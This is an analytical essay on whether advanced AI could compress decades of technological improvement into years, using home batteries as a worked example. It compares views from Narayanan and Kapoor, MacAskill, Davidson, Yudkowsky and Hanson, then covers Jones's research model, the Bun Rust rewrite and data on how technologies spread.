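Forecasters have nevertheless begun to use these features for technologies with no commercial record. Tang, Noll and colleagues conclude in *Nuclear energy* that the leading designs for fusion power are unlikely to become competitive because their costs will fall too slowly. They expect a learning rate of 2% to 8% because the plants are large, extremely complex and need moderate customisation. Earlier projections assumed 8% to 20%. The cost would halve after about three doublings of experience at a learning rate of 20%, more than eight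 at 8%, and 34 at 2%.

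## Three views of how fast advanced AI could exploit a new technology

The forecast for fusion assumes that people will do the engineering. If AI did it instead, some researchers would still expect improvement to take about as long as in the past, because tests, regulators and customers would continue to limit the pace. Others expect decades of progress within a few years. A third group thinks we can infer little from past rates, since a much better designer could skip most of the steps that people had to take.

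Few of these writers discuss what happens to a product once it is cheap. They write about AI, scientific research and the growth of industry, so we mostly have to infer what they would expect of a home battery.

### The case that testing, rules and habits set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making products that use them, and the spread of those products through society. Each step has its own speed, so a sudden advance in methods does not make product development or adoption equally fast.

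Their evidence is strongest for uses where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for such caution is that complex models can fail in ways their makers don't foresee. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

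Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to show that some faults appear only in real use. It can also support the opposite conclusion, because the mistake was visible in the list of inputs and a more careful designer might have caught it before any hospital bought the tool. If so, better designers would need fewer trials, though a regulator might still insist on them.

The favourite historical example is the electric factory. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan describes how factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else. This didn't work, and the gains came only once they gave up the central engine with its belts and gears, took power where they needed it, and rearranged the building around the assembly line. That took 40 years, and it changed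 how firms trained, hired and dismissed workers.

AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter Narayanan and Kapoor named after their essay, argues that an AI could not get past such obstacles by improving itself, because they lie outside the system and a better technical design would not remove them. Its example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the problems this delay causes.

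On this view, an AI might design a better home battery cell in an afternoon, but its intelligence wouldn't shorten the delays that follow. Somebody would still have to show that the cell lasts 15 years and doesn't catch fire, a regulator would have to approve it, and most households would wait until their old battery wore out.

However, the 40 years in the factory example were the time factories took to adopt motors, not the time it took to make better ones. Slow adoption would slow improvement only to the extent that Wright's law holds, since makers who sell few batteries gain little experience and little money for research.

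Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, gives what is probably the best reply in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan. They discuss the idea that AI has to learn many tasks "within real organizations doing real tasks". Cotra argues that replacing every job would take a long time because the most cautious hospitals and law firms would be slow to change, but that the first large consequences need only one place where nobody is cautious. Cotra's main worry is that AI companies will use their systems almost entirely for further AI research, so that the outside world sees little until the systems are very capable. In the battery industry, a new firm with an empty field and no existing workforce to reorganise could arrange its factory around AI from the first day, though it would still need a fire certificate.

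Cotra also asks what would happen if AI could learn from games, computer code and simulations, where it can practice easily, and apply the skill to messy real-world tasks. Narayanan accepts that this would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis". A slow and expensive agent that could reliably plan a wedding would also convince Narayanan, who doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

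By July 2026, Narayanan was attaching a condition to this position. He said in the keynote that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself, though he also said that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview with Mounk the same year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he still expected the effects to unfold over decades. People who expect compressed progress think this kind of discontinuity is likely, so part of the disagreement is over whether one will occur.

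### The case for decades of progress in a few years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its argument on the growth of research effort. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. To estimate how fast AI's contribution grows, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply two trends. Running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times as efficient each year, and the computing available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers that companies could run grows 25-fold a year. Improvements that developers make after a model's main training might raise this to 75-fold.

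Even if AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, it adds little to the total while AI does only a tiny share of research, but it soon makes up almost all of the total once AI does as much research as people do. Human effort growing 4% a year takes a century to increase about 50-fold, and AI effort growing 25-fold a year would increase that much in roughly 15 months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as the supply of power, and they allow for a further 1,000-fold gain from better algorithms. Together these make a ten-million-fold increase over a decade, or about fivefold a year, which is half the recent pace. To illustrate a tenfold acceleration, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The number of transistors on a chip would have grown a million-fold in four years instead of about 40.

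They also expect the acceleration to be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, because researchers in those fields can make a lot of progress through reasoning and simulation. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive. Testing a battery over thousands of charges takes time, as a clinical trial does, so "a century in a decade" is a poor forecast for batteries even if it is right on average.

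**Software that improves itself.** The fastest improvement would be in software, which requires no factories. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI took over all the work of AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Better software would make the AI systems doing the research more productive, and they would then improve the software faster. But the easy improvements come first, so each doubling of the software's ability takes more work than the one before.

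The outcome depends on which effect is larger. Suppose each doubling of the software makes the AI researchers twice as productive, and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of the software | If each takes 1.5 times the work of the last | If each takes 2.5 times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 15 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 19 months |
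| Fourth | 5.1 months | 23 months |

In the middle column, progress accelerates, and without other limits there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. In the right-hand column, progress slows despite the same feedback. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the last, and slows if it takes more.

To assess whether AI progress would accelerate, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In image recognition, for instance, the computing needed to run a program of a given accuracy fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which suggests that AI progress would accelerate.

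This comparison probably overstates the feedback. Those researchers also had far more computing for their experiments each year, which accounts for some of the progress. In the scenario that Eth and Davidson describe, the supply of computing is fixed. They name this as one of two main obstacles, along with the months it takes to train each new generation of models. They reply that experiments and training runs have become more efficient in the past and could continue to do so. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much of the lost growth in computing those gains would offset.

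The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued for a similar acceleration in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published in November 2026. Patel (2026) expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He argues that AI research suits machines because its results are easy to score, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Methods invented for a narrow purpose have also often turned out to be general. The transformer, for example, was designed for translation but proved good at writing and making images. Patel admits that GPT-6 still can't edit his videos, even though it can solve famous open problems in mathematics.

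Some people inside the industry go further. Clark (2026) said it is evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", citing AI's work at the frontier of science. The claim appears in *Import AI 477*, which printed a lecture given to the International Monetary Fund that October.

**Factories that build factories.** A new battery still has to be manufactured. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages in which AI could speed up physical production. First, AI directs human workers through earpieces or screens, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with present-day technology a system of robots and factories could build a copy of itself in about a year. Finally, very small machines that assemble materials atom by atom could double in number within days or weeks. Davidson and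 Hadshar base their estimate for the last stage on experience curves and on small organisms, which already reproduce that quickly.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to reach a similar figure for the middle stage, estimating that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If robots, machines and mines worth $1 billion can produce another $1 billion worth of robots, machines and mines in a year without human workers, the stock doubles every year for as long as there are raw materials. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss doubling times as short as a week and argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a second factory can be built by copying the first, without any new ideas.

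However, doubling the quantity of a technology does not double its quality. At a learning rate of 20%, even a robot economy that doubled its experience every year would take ten years to make batteries ten times cheaper by experience alone. For experience to double every week, the robots would have to become a different kind of machine. A cleverer workforce would not necessarily raise the learning rate. An AI that learned ten times as much from each battery would in effect start with ten times the experience, which would cut the cost by about half once but leave the learning rate unchanged.

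The strongest evidence against the compression view comes from past technologies. Their pace of improvement had little visible connection with either the number of patents in the technology domains Benson and Magee studied or the surge of government funding for renewable energy. But no government has ever increased research on a technology 25-fold in a year, so the record can't show what such an increase would do.

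There are doubts about the software loop as well. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but won't cause a sudden takeoff. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, written after a week among San Francisco's AI researchers, Lambert (2026) explained that many of them disagree with him because they see AI getting much better at the engineering around a model, such as running a job across thousands of chips. He expects AI to surpass people at this within a few years and to make experiments far easier to run. But he wrote that easier experiments "will not make our models dramatically different in nature", and that good ideas will be scarce.

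In late November, Patel (2026) brought the two sides together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debating Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the forecast *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leads to AI better than any human expert at over 50%, while Erdil put it at around 20%. Both attributed the difference mainly to their views on the software loop. Erdil doubts that AIs with a fixed pool of chips and data could keep multiplying their own progress until they achieved something like "10 years of progress in six months". He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing far more examples than a person does will then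 disappear fairly quickly.

Their views are closer than they sound. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and if he is right, someone inventing a new battery in the 2040s would still be working in a world with advanced AI. They also agreed that a one-in-five chance is high enough to require a plan. But the debate was about AI, and neither number is an estimate of how quickly a superhuman researcher could get a factory to produce a better battery cell.

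### The case that physics is a better guide than history

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a technological trend mostly reflects the limits of the people who produced it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates this with Moore's law. If chip designers thought a million times as fast as people do, they would do a year's thinking in half a minute, and Yudkowsky asks whether anyone would still expect the doublings to come at the old pace. If not, the old pace depended on the human engineers as well as the chips, and changing the engineers would change it.

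The paper is about how much a mind gains by working on its own design, and part of its evidence comes from evolution. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Natural selection, still the same blind process, made that change in a few million years and produced a species that could go to the moon. Yudkowsky infers that a modest improvement in a mind can enormously improve what it achieves. He had already suggested in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a perfect reasoner would think of general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three frames of video of a falling apple. On this view, people need so much data because they use it so inefficiently.

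If that is right, a forecaster should ask what physics allows and how hard the design is to find. Good lithium-ion cells store about 300 watt-hours per kilogram. A lithium–air battery, which combines lithium with oxygen from the air, could in theory store about 3,500 watt-hours per kilogram of active material. At the rate of improvement measured for batteries (k = 0.07), a tenfold gain takes 33 years. A forecaster following Yudkowsky's reasoning would disregard that figure and ask how long a far better chemist would need to make lithium–air batteries work.

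Nuclear weapons are the standard example. AI Impacts studied them as part of a search for sudden jumps in technological trends. It found that the first atomic bombs increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, but that there was no clear jump in energy per dollar. One objection to such studies is that a historian can nearly always find some measure and time span for which progress looks smooth. The facts that mattered for the world after 1945 were that fission was possible at all and that a kilogram of uranium can release roughly 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Physicists could work this out from the masses of atoms, but nobody could have learned it by extending the trend for conventional explosives.

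The development of the atomic bomb also supports the argument. New inventions usually work badly at first. The first laser, in 1960, gave a purer light than any lamp but had hardly any immediate use, and steam engines pumped mines for most of a century before they could pull a train. The uranium bomb, however, worked in its first full trial, over Hiroshima. Enriched uranium was too scarce to build a series of crude versions, so the designers relied on calculation and on tests of the parts. Less than 2% of the bomb's uranium underwent fission, so the design was far from the physical limit, but it was still far more powerful than any earlier conventional bomb.

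Physics has also been a better guide than past trends in less dramatic cases. In 1960, a forecaster could have predicted from the theoretical maximum of the steam cycle, but not from the past trend, that the efficiency of American coal plants was about to level off. So forecasts based on physical limits don't always predict faster progress than forecasts based on trends.

But knowing a limit is much easier than approaching it. Chemists have known about lithium–air for decades, and their cells still wear out too quickly to sell. The bomb's designers were also unusual in having a theory good enough to calculate with before anyone had built a weapon. Steam engineers had no such theory, because Newcomen's engine came more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits an engine's efficiency. Battery chemistry is in between. Researchers can confidently calculate the energy in a reaction,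 but have trouble predicting the slow side reactions that ruin a cell after 500 charges.

### Improvement spread across an economy of tools

The economist Robin Hanson gave a different reply when he debated Yudkowsky in 2008, and the philosopher Magnus Vinding later developed it in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016). They hold that the ability to make things better is spread across millions of tools, firms and skills rather than concentrated in any one mind, and that each is improved by people who know it well. Hanson argued that progress consists mostly of many small, specialised gains, so a single project improving itself in isolation would have to outdo everything the rest of the world supplies.

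Vinding draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with chimpanzees, arguing that the human brain alone can't explain the moon landing. Human brains reached roughly their present size long before farming began, and the stock of language, knowledge and tools kept growing after that. A person of average ability with a modern laboratory can do things that no genius could have done in the year 1000.

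In the battery factory, a design near the physical limit needs tools of similar quality. The new cell might require purer lithium than any supplier sells and a coating machine that no firm makes, and that machine might need better bearings. A brilliant designer can specify all of these, but somebody has to make the bearings before the coating machine, and the coating machine before the cell. The Manhattan Project shows the need for this kind of construction as well as the power of theory, since most of its money went on plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium.

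Hanson extrapolates from the history of whole economies, and on his view change could be very fast. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* divides human history into three periods of exponential growth. The economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Each transition took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. If a fourth period sped growth up by as much as farming or industry did, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Two earlier transitions are very little evidence, but they show that someone can reject Yudkowsky's lone designer, take the past as a guide and still expect faster growth than Binder does.

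The argument about tools is therefore strongest against the idea that one AI project could leap ahead while everyone else made no progress, and weaker against Davidson and Hadshar's view, in which the whole chain of suppliers speeds up together. Suppliers would still have to develop the coating machine and its bearings in sequence, but each step would take less time.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over whether history is the right guide comes from different answers to a few factual questions. Some of the answers in the table are inferred, because no side addresses every question.

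| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | MacAskill, Davidson and colleagues | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fills the time between one version and a much better one? | Tests in real use, approval and reorganisation | Mostly research, with slow experiments in some fields | Human trial and error, much of it avoidable |
| How far can theory and simulation replace trials? | Not far where mistakes are costly | Far in some fields, less in others | Very far, for a good enough designer |
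| Can AI keep speeding up its own progress on a fixed stock of chips? | It matters little, since the limits are elsewhere | Probably | Yes |
| How soon could industry build a copy of itself without workers? | No figure; change takes decades | About a year, later weeks or days | Quickly, by way of new kinds of machine |
| How much does a better product wait on better tools elsewhere? | A great deal | A great deal, but the tools speed up too | Little |

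Hanson and Vinding part from Yudkowsky mainly on the last row, and Erdil from Kokotajlo on the third.

Some of these questions may get partial answers soon. Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If a robot learned to fold laundry mostly in simulation, that would be the kind of transfer Narayanan agreed would count against a speed limit. Patel suggests two tests relevant to the second row: how quickly an AI masters a game it has never seen, and whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Working out general relativity that way would strongly support Yudkowsky's claim that people waste most of their evidence. The question in the top row can be studied without waiting for future AI, because the development records of existing products can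 show how the development time was spent.

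## How much of the historical time could AI remove?

A forecaster who knows how the makers of a product spent their time can estimate how much of it AI would save. Suppose that home batteries improve at k = 0.12, a middling rate among technologies with long records. A hundredfold improvement then takes 4.61/0.12 years, or about 38, because 4.61 is the natural logarithm of 100. Some of that time goes on thinking, meaning research, design and programming. Some goes on experiments, including tests of safety and lifetime, and the rest on production, which means building factories, refitting them and learning to run them. If AI speeds up each activity by its own factor, then

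new time = old time × the sum of (each activity's share of the old time / its speed-up)

The shares and speed-ups in this example are illustrative. There seems to be no published measurement of how a typical product's improvement time divides up.

| Activity | Share of the time | Years without AI | Speed-up from AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 50% | 19.2 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Experiments | 30% | 11.5 | 3 | 3.8 |
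| Production | 20% | 7.7 | 1 (none) | 7.7 |
| Total | 100% | 38.4 | 3.3 | 11.7 |

AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as people therefore cuts 38 years to about 12. If thinking took no time, the total would fall by only about two more months. Making experiments six times as fast, instead of three times, would save almost two years.

The activities AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can go. If production takes 20% of the time and AI doesn't speed it up, the whole process can never go more than five times as fast. For "a century in a decade" to be true of batteries, the activities AI doesn't speed up must have taken less than a tenth of the historical time.

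### Other shares and other rates

The next table keeps the same speed-ups but varies the starting rate and the mix of work. In the "mostly thinking" column, thinking takes 90% of the time and experiments take 10%, as might be the case for software. In the last column, thinking takes 20%, experiments 50% and production 30%.

| Improvement rate (k) | Years to a hundredfold gain without AI | Mostly thinking | The mixture above | Mostly testing and production |
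|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 154 | 6.5 | 47 | 72 |
| 0.07 | 66 | 2.8 | 20 | 31 |
| 0.12 | 38 | 1.6 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.35 | 13 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 6.2 |

The mix of thinking, testing and production that a technology needs can matter as much as its historical rate of improvement. A technology that used to improve at a rate of 0.03 but needs mostly thinking would take about as long as one that used to improve at 0.35 but needs mostly testing and production. In practice, the mix and the rate are probably related, since some of the fastest-improving technologies are software and algorithms, which need no factories.

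The formula assumes that the activities happen one after another. If a team designs its next cell while a year-long test of the last one is running, faster design saves no time unless the test also gets shorter. The formula also assumes that AI would need as many experiments and factory refits as people did. An AI that could skip every second version of the battery would halve both, cutting the 12 years to six. Yudkowsky expects AI to skip many such steps, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect tests and approvals to take up most of the time.

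### Jones's model of research

An economic model reaches similar conclusions from spending instead of time. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget between the two so as to make the fastest progress. The rate of progress is proportional to

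(average of x^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where x is the output of one task and θ measures how badly a weak task holds back the rest. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and brilliance at one task makes up for weakness at another. If θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, in which the smallest values count most. Take two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and let one of them improve without limit. The ordinary average also rises without limit, but the harmonic mean never gets above 2. Jones points out that computer scientists use the same mean in Amdahl's law, which relates a system's speed to the speed of its parts. The time formula above is another version of that law.

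Jones mostly works with θ = −1. A 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about −1, though it looked at how results varied with the people on a team, not the machines. Jones also supports this value by noting that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace.

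Machines, buildings and materials account for about a third of research spending. If all the tasks this spending covers became infinitely productive, progress would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/3)², or 2.25. If AI could do only half of them, because the rest involve equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, the factor would be 1.44.

The time formula would give 1.5 instead of 2.25, because removing a third of the time leaves two-thirds. The extra factor of 1.5 comes from money. Once a third of the work costs nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks. Those tasks then get 1.5 times as much money as before, and in the model they go 1.5 times as fast. This is reasonable for some work, since a second testing machine doubles the number of cells a laboratory can test. But more money can't make a five-year test of one cell finish in three years,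 so the time formula is probably the better guide for batteries.

The gains are much larger if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The table shows the largest gains Jones's model allows when machines are infinitely good at every task they do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible, however clever the AI is, until it can do slightly more than half of what human researchers do. Above that share, the more tasks AI can do, the less productive it needs to be at them. With 60% of the tasks automated, machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and with 80% only about 10 times. Advanced AI would pass the threshold easily in mathematics or software. In drug development or battery chemistry, equipment and waiting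 would still limit the speed-up.

These factors describe only the initial jump. Jones cites evidence that progress becomes harder as a field advances, both in computer chips and in the whole economy. If so, later gains would be smaller. An economy also depends on many products. If AI improved batteries tenfold but did not improve house-building, spending and labour would shift towards house-building, and the average improvement across the economy would be much less than tenfold.

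### Thinking

The best evidence for a very large speed-up in thinking comes from mathematics. Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, and the obvious method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n grids. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and other mathematicians had lowered it to 2.371 by 2024, according to iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site, but nobody knew how much lower it could go.

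In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that a matrix multiplication exponent of 2.25 is achievable, and on 24 November it published a proof that no lower exponent is possible. Kasanmascheff outlines the second proof in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The proof starts from networks that sort a list and compare neighbouring entries to find repeats. An exponent below 2.25 would make it possible to compress many of these networks into one that is smaller than the minimum size needed for the task.

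At the average pace from 1969 to 2024, mathematicians would have needed another 15 years to get from 2.371 to 2.25. At the recent pace, they would have needed far longer, because new records were changing only the third decimal place. HeadTopics, a news aggregator, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model had been working on the lower limit since the company's release of 6 October. The model therefore took seven weeks to settle a question that had been open for 57 years, a ratio of more than 400. That ratio exaggerates the speed-up, since few mathematicians worked on the question in any given year, and the problems an AI fails to solve attract less notice. Still, it makes a 100-fold speed-up in pure thinking look reasonable.

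For a matrix with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps to roughly a fifth, all else being equal. But NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* explains that the result won't make computers or chatbots faster any time soon. More thinking can also reveal a limit, as this proof does by showing that the exponent can't go any lower.

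Reading the results takes time too. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes how Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT found a second major result inside the November proof, about how many logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for repeats. Researchers had been stuck on that kind of question since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the result, and Zamir, who called the text long and hard to follow, was unsure whether anyone at the company had noticed it. If people have to understand each step before they build on it, AI can't remove the time they spend reading.

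### From thinking to a finished program

One software project shows how much time AI can save when the result has to work. Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, with about 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. His account (Bun, 2026) includes an hourly log of the work. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Up to 64 copies of Claude, under his supervision, finished in 11 days, about 33 times as fast.

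| Stage reached | Days after the start |
|---|---|
| All 535,496 lines translated, though the program did not yet run | About 2 |
| All tests passed and the new version merged | 11 |
| In use inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 44 |
| Stable version released to everyone | 108 |

Claude added almost 800,000 lines on the first day. Most of the remaining time before the merge was spent correcting about 16,000 errors and getting the program to pass its tests. According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first round of testing took about two days and the second about three. The new version appeared in Claude Code a month after the merge, and Willison (2026) reports that hardly anyone noticed. Bun (2026) announced the stable release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge.

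The project took three and a half months up to that release. If Sumner's year would have included the final preparations, the speed-up was about 3.4. If the team would have needed another 14 weeks after that year, it was about 4.3. Both figures are far below the speed-up of 33 for the translation alone. Part of the delay had other causes, because the release also contained many new features and fixed more than 2,900 issues.

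Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, followed the project from outside and doubted that the translation was finished after 11 days. Between 9 and 27 July, the number of AI-written changes waiting for approval rose from 1,277 to 2,475. Lockwood calculated that running the automatic checks on all of them, one after another, would take 86 days. He also suspected the full cost was approaching $800,000, well above the $165,000 Sumner gave for the first 11 days. Bun still released the new version less than four weeks later, but the growing queue is what we would expect from the time formula when writing speeds up far more than checking.

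A second rewrite gives a similar figure. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported in November 2026 that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines of Rust, in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with AI, backed by a team. The engineer estimated the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which implies a three- to sevenfold speed-up.

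Both projects started with a working program to copy, so nobody had to discover what the new one should do. Bun also had a test suite that makes about a million separate checks, so Claude could find out within minutes whether a change had worked. Gergely thinks the method depends on having tests that good. A battery maker has no comparable tests for a new cell, whose worst faults may appear only after years of use.

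### Experiments

AI can save time on experiments by choosing better ones, shortening each one, or running more at once. OpenAI's protein work is an example of choosing better experiments. In November 2026, the company reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins meant to bind to chosen targets, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and pick candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in the laboratory.

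At that success rate, a laboratory has to test about nine designs for each one that works, and a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of containing at least one success. If an older method had succeeded 1% of the time (an invented figure), the laboratory would have needed about 100 tests per success, so the better designer would have cut the number of tests by a factor of 11. The time would fall by less, because a laboratory can often test 100 proteins side by side almost as quickly as nine. The main savings would be in money and rounds of testing. Binding to a target is only the first requirement for a medicine, which still has to prove safe in animals and people.

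Jones makes the same point about AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It made that important task enormously faster, but drug design involves so many other tasks that the whole process has not sped up very much.

The slow experiment for a battery is the lifetime test. A home battery that charges and discharges once a day goes through about 5,500 cycles in 15 years. A laboratory that runs four cycles a day finishes the test in under four years. If AI could reliably predict the outcome from the first 500 cycles, the test would take about four months, a further 11-fold reduction. But to learn to make that prediction, AI would need complete records from similar cells, and a really new chemistry has none. The first cells of a new type might therefore need the full test before later versions could use the short one.

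Simulation can't yet replace the test, because chemists have trouble predicting the slow side reactions that ruin a battery. Running more tests at once helps engineers compare cells, but it doesn't make each cell age faster. The factor of three for experiments is therefore a guess. The true figure could be close to 1 for a new chemistry and above 10 for a small change to a familiar one.

### Production

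Firms have built factories much faster than usual when speed mattered more than cost. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in April 1941 and finished the first aircraft in September 1942, but didn't reach the planned rate of about one an hour until 1944. Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai car factory in January 2019 and delivered the first cars in late December. Reusing an existing plant can be even faster. Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars peaked four months after production began.

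These cases are famous because they were fast, and the firms already knew how to make similar products. If an ordinary battery factory takes two or three years to build, finishing one in a year would make construction two to three times as fast. Willow Run suggests that reaching full output could then take longer than building the factory. AI could help by planning the work and finding faults, but concrete still has to set, and suppliers have to deliver machines that other customers also want.

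The example's assumption that production doesn't speed up at all is therefore cautious, but it might be too optimistic if a hundredfold better battery needs materials that nobody yet mines in quantity. Better planning also can't replace the experience that manufacturers gain only by making things. In American factories during the Second World War, about half of the improvement came with experience.

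We can put some of these figures into the formula, with the same shares as before. If thinking goes 30 times as fast, as in the translation of Bun, but experiments go only twice as fast and production doesn't change, a hundredfold better battery takes 14 years. If thinking still goes 30 times as fast, but experiments go 11 times as fast and production three times, it takes a little over four years. Even that is a ninefold speed-up, short of tenfold. Both results depend on shares that nobody has measured. If production took 40% of the time and thinking 30%, the two times would be 22 years and about six and a half years.

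### Adoption

A battery can be excellent for years before most households own one, so a forecaster should estimate adoption separately and not add it to the total. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, collected 120 historical records of technologies spreading, the oldest of which follows the growth of monasteries in the 1100s. After adjusting for speed, starting date and final level, he found that nearly all of them follow one curve:

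growth rate now = initial growth rate × (1 − f^(2/3))

where f is the fraction of the final level that the technology has reached. At 10% of the final level, growth is still 78% of its initial rate, and at half it is 37%. This curve accounts for 93% of the variation in the records.

Technologies follow the same curve at very different speeds. The slowest began with a growth rate of about 0.04 a year, at which it takes almost 150 years to go from 10% to 90% of the final level. At an initial rate of 0.50, it takes 12 years. Newer technologies in the data spread faster than older ones, but Wagenvoort warns that this may partly result from how he selected them. He included only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their final level, which leaves out recent ones that are spreading slowly.

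*Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* tested whether products that improve quickly also spread quickly, using 18 products sold in the United States and the improvement rate of each product's main component.

| Product (main component) | Component's k | Years from launch to 10% of households | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher (electric motor) | 0.03 | 50 | 35 |
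| Refrigerator (electric motor) | 0.03 | 13 | 11 |
| Car (piston engine) | 0.07 | 17 | 11 |
| Personal computer (microprocessor) | 0.36 | 11 | 14 |
| Mobile phone (wireless transmission) | 0.26 | 11 | 7 |
| DVD player (optical storage) | 0.27 | 3 | 4 |

Products that improved faster also tended to spread faster, most clearly before they reached 10% of their possible users. Before that point, the improvement rate accounted for 45% of the variation in adoption speed (on a logarithmic scale), but between 30% and 50% of possible users it accounted for only 15%. There are large exceptions, such as refrigerators, which reached half of households about as quickly as personal computers did, although microprocessors improved 12 times as fast as electric motors. A household gets most of the benefit of a refrigerator from the first one that works. Among household products with the same improvement rate,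 those that cost more than about $1,000 initially spread less than half as fast as cheaper ones.

Woo and Magee also checked whether improvement slows once a product is common, as the life-cycle view predicts. They compared how fast each product's main component improved from the start of its record until 10% adoption with how fast it improved from the same start until 50% adoption. The rate over the longer period was lower for 10 of the 18 products and higher for the other eight, which is about what chance would produce. But this is a weak test, because the longer period includes all the early years, which would hide much of a later slowdown.

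These results allow a rough estimate of how much AI would speed up adoption of the home battery. In the first example, AI raised k from 0.12 to about 0.39. If the pattern across the 18 products also held for a single product whose k rose, early adoption would be about twice as fast, so a battery that would have taken 12 years to reach a tenth of households would take about six. Later adoption would speed up less, because most of the remaining households would be waiting for an old battery to wear out or would have no use for one.

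AI is improving much faster than it is spreading. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare surveys that seem to contradict each other. The US Census Bureau found that about 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. The Census sample is representative, and nearly all the firms in it are small. McKinsey's respondents are mostly large companies and don't represent business as a whole.

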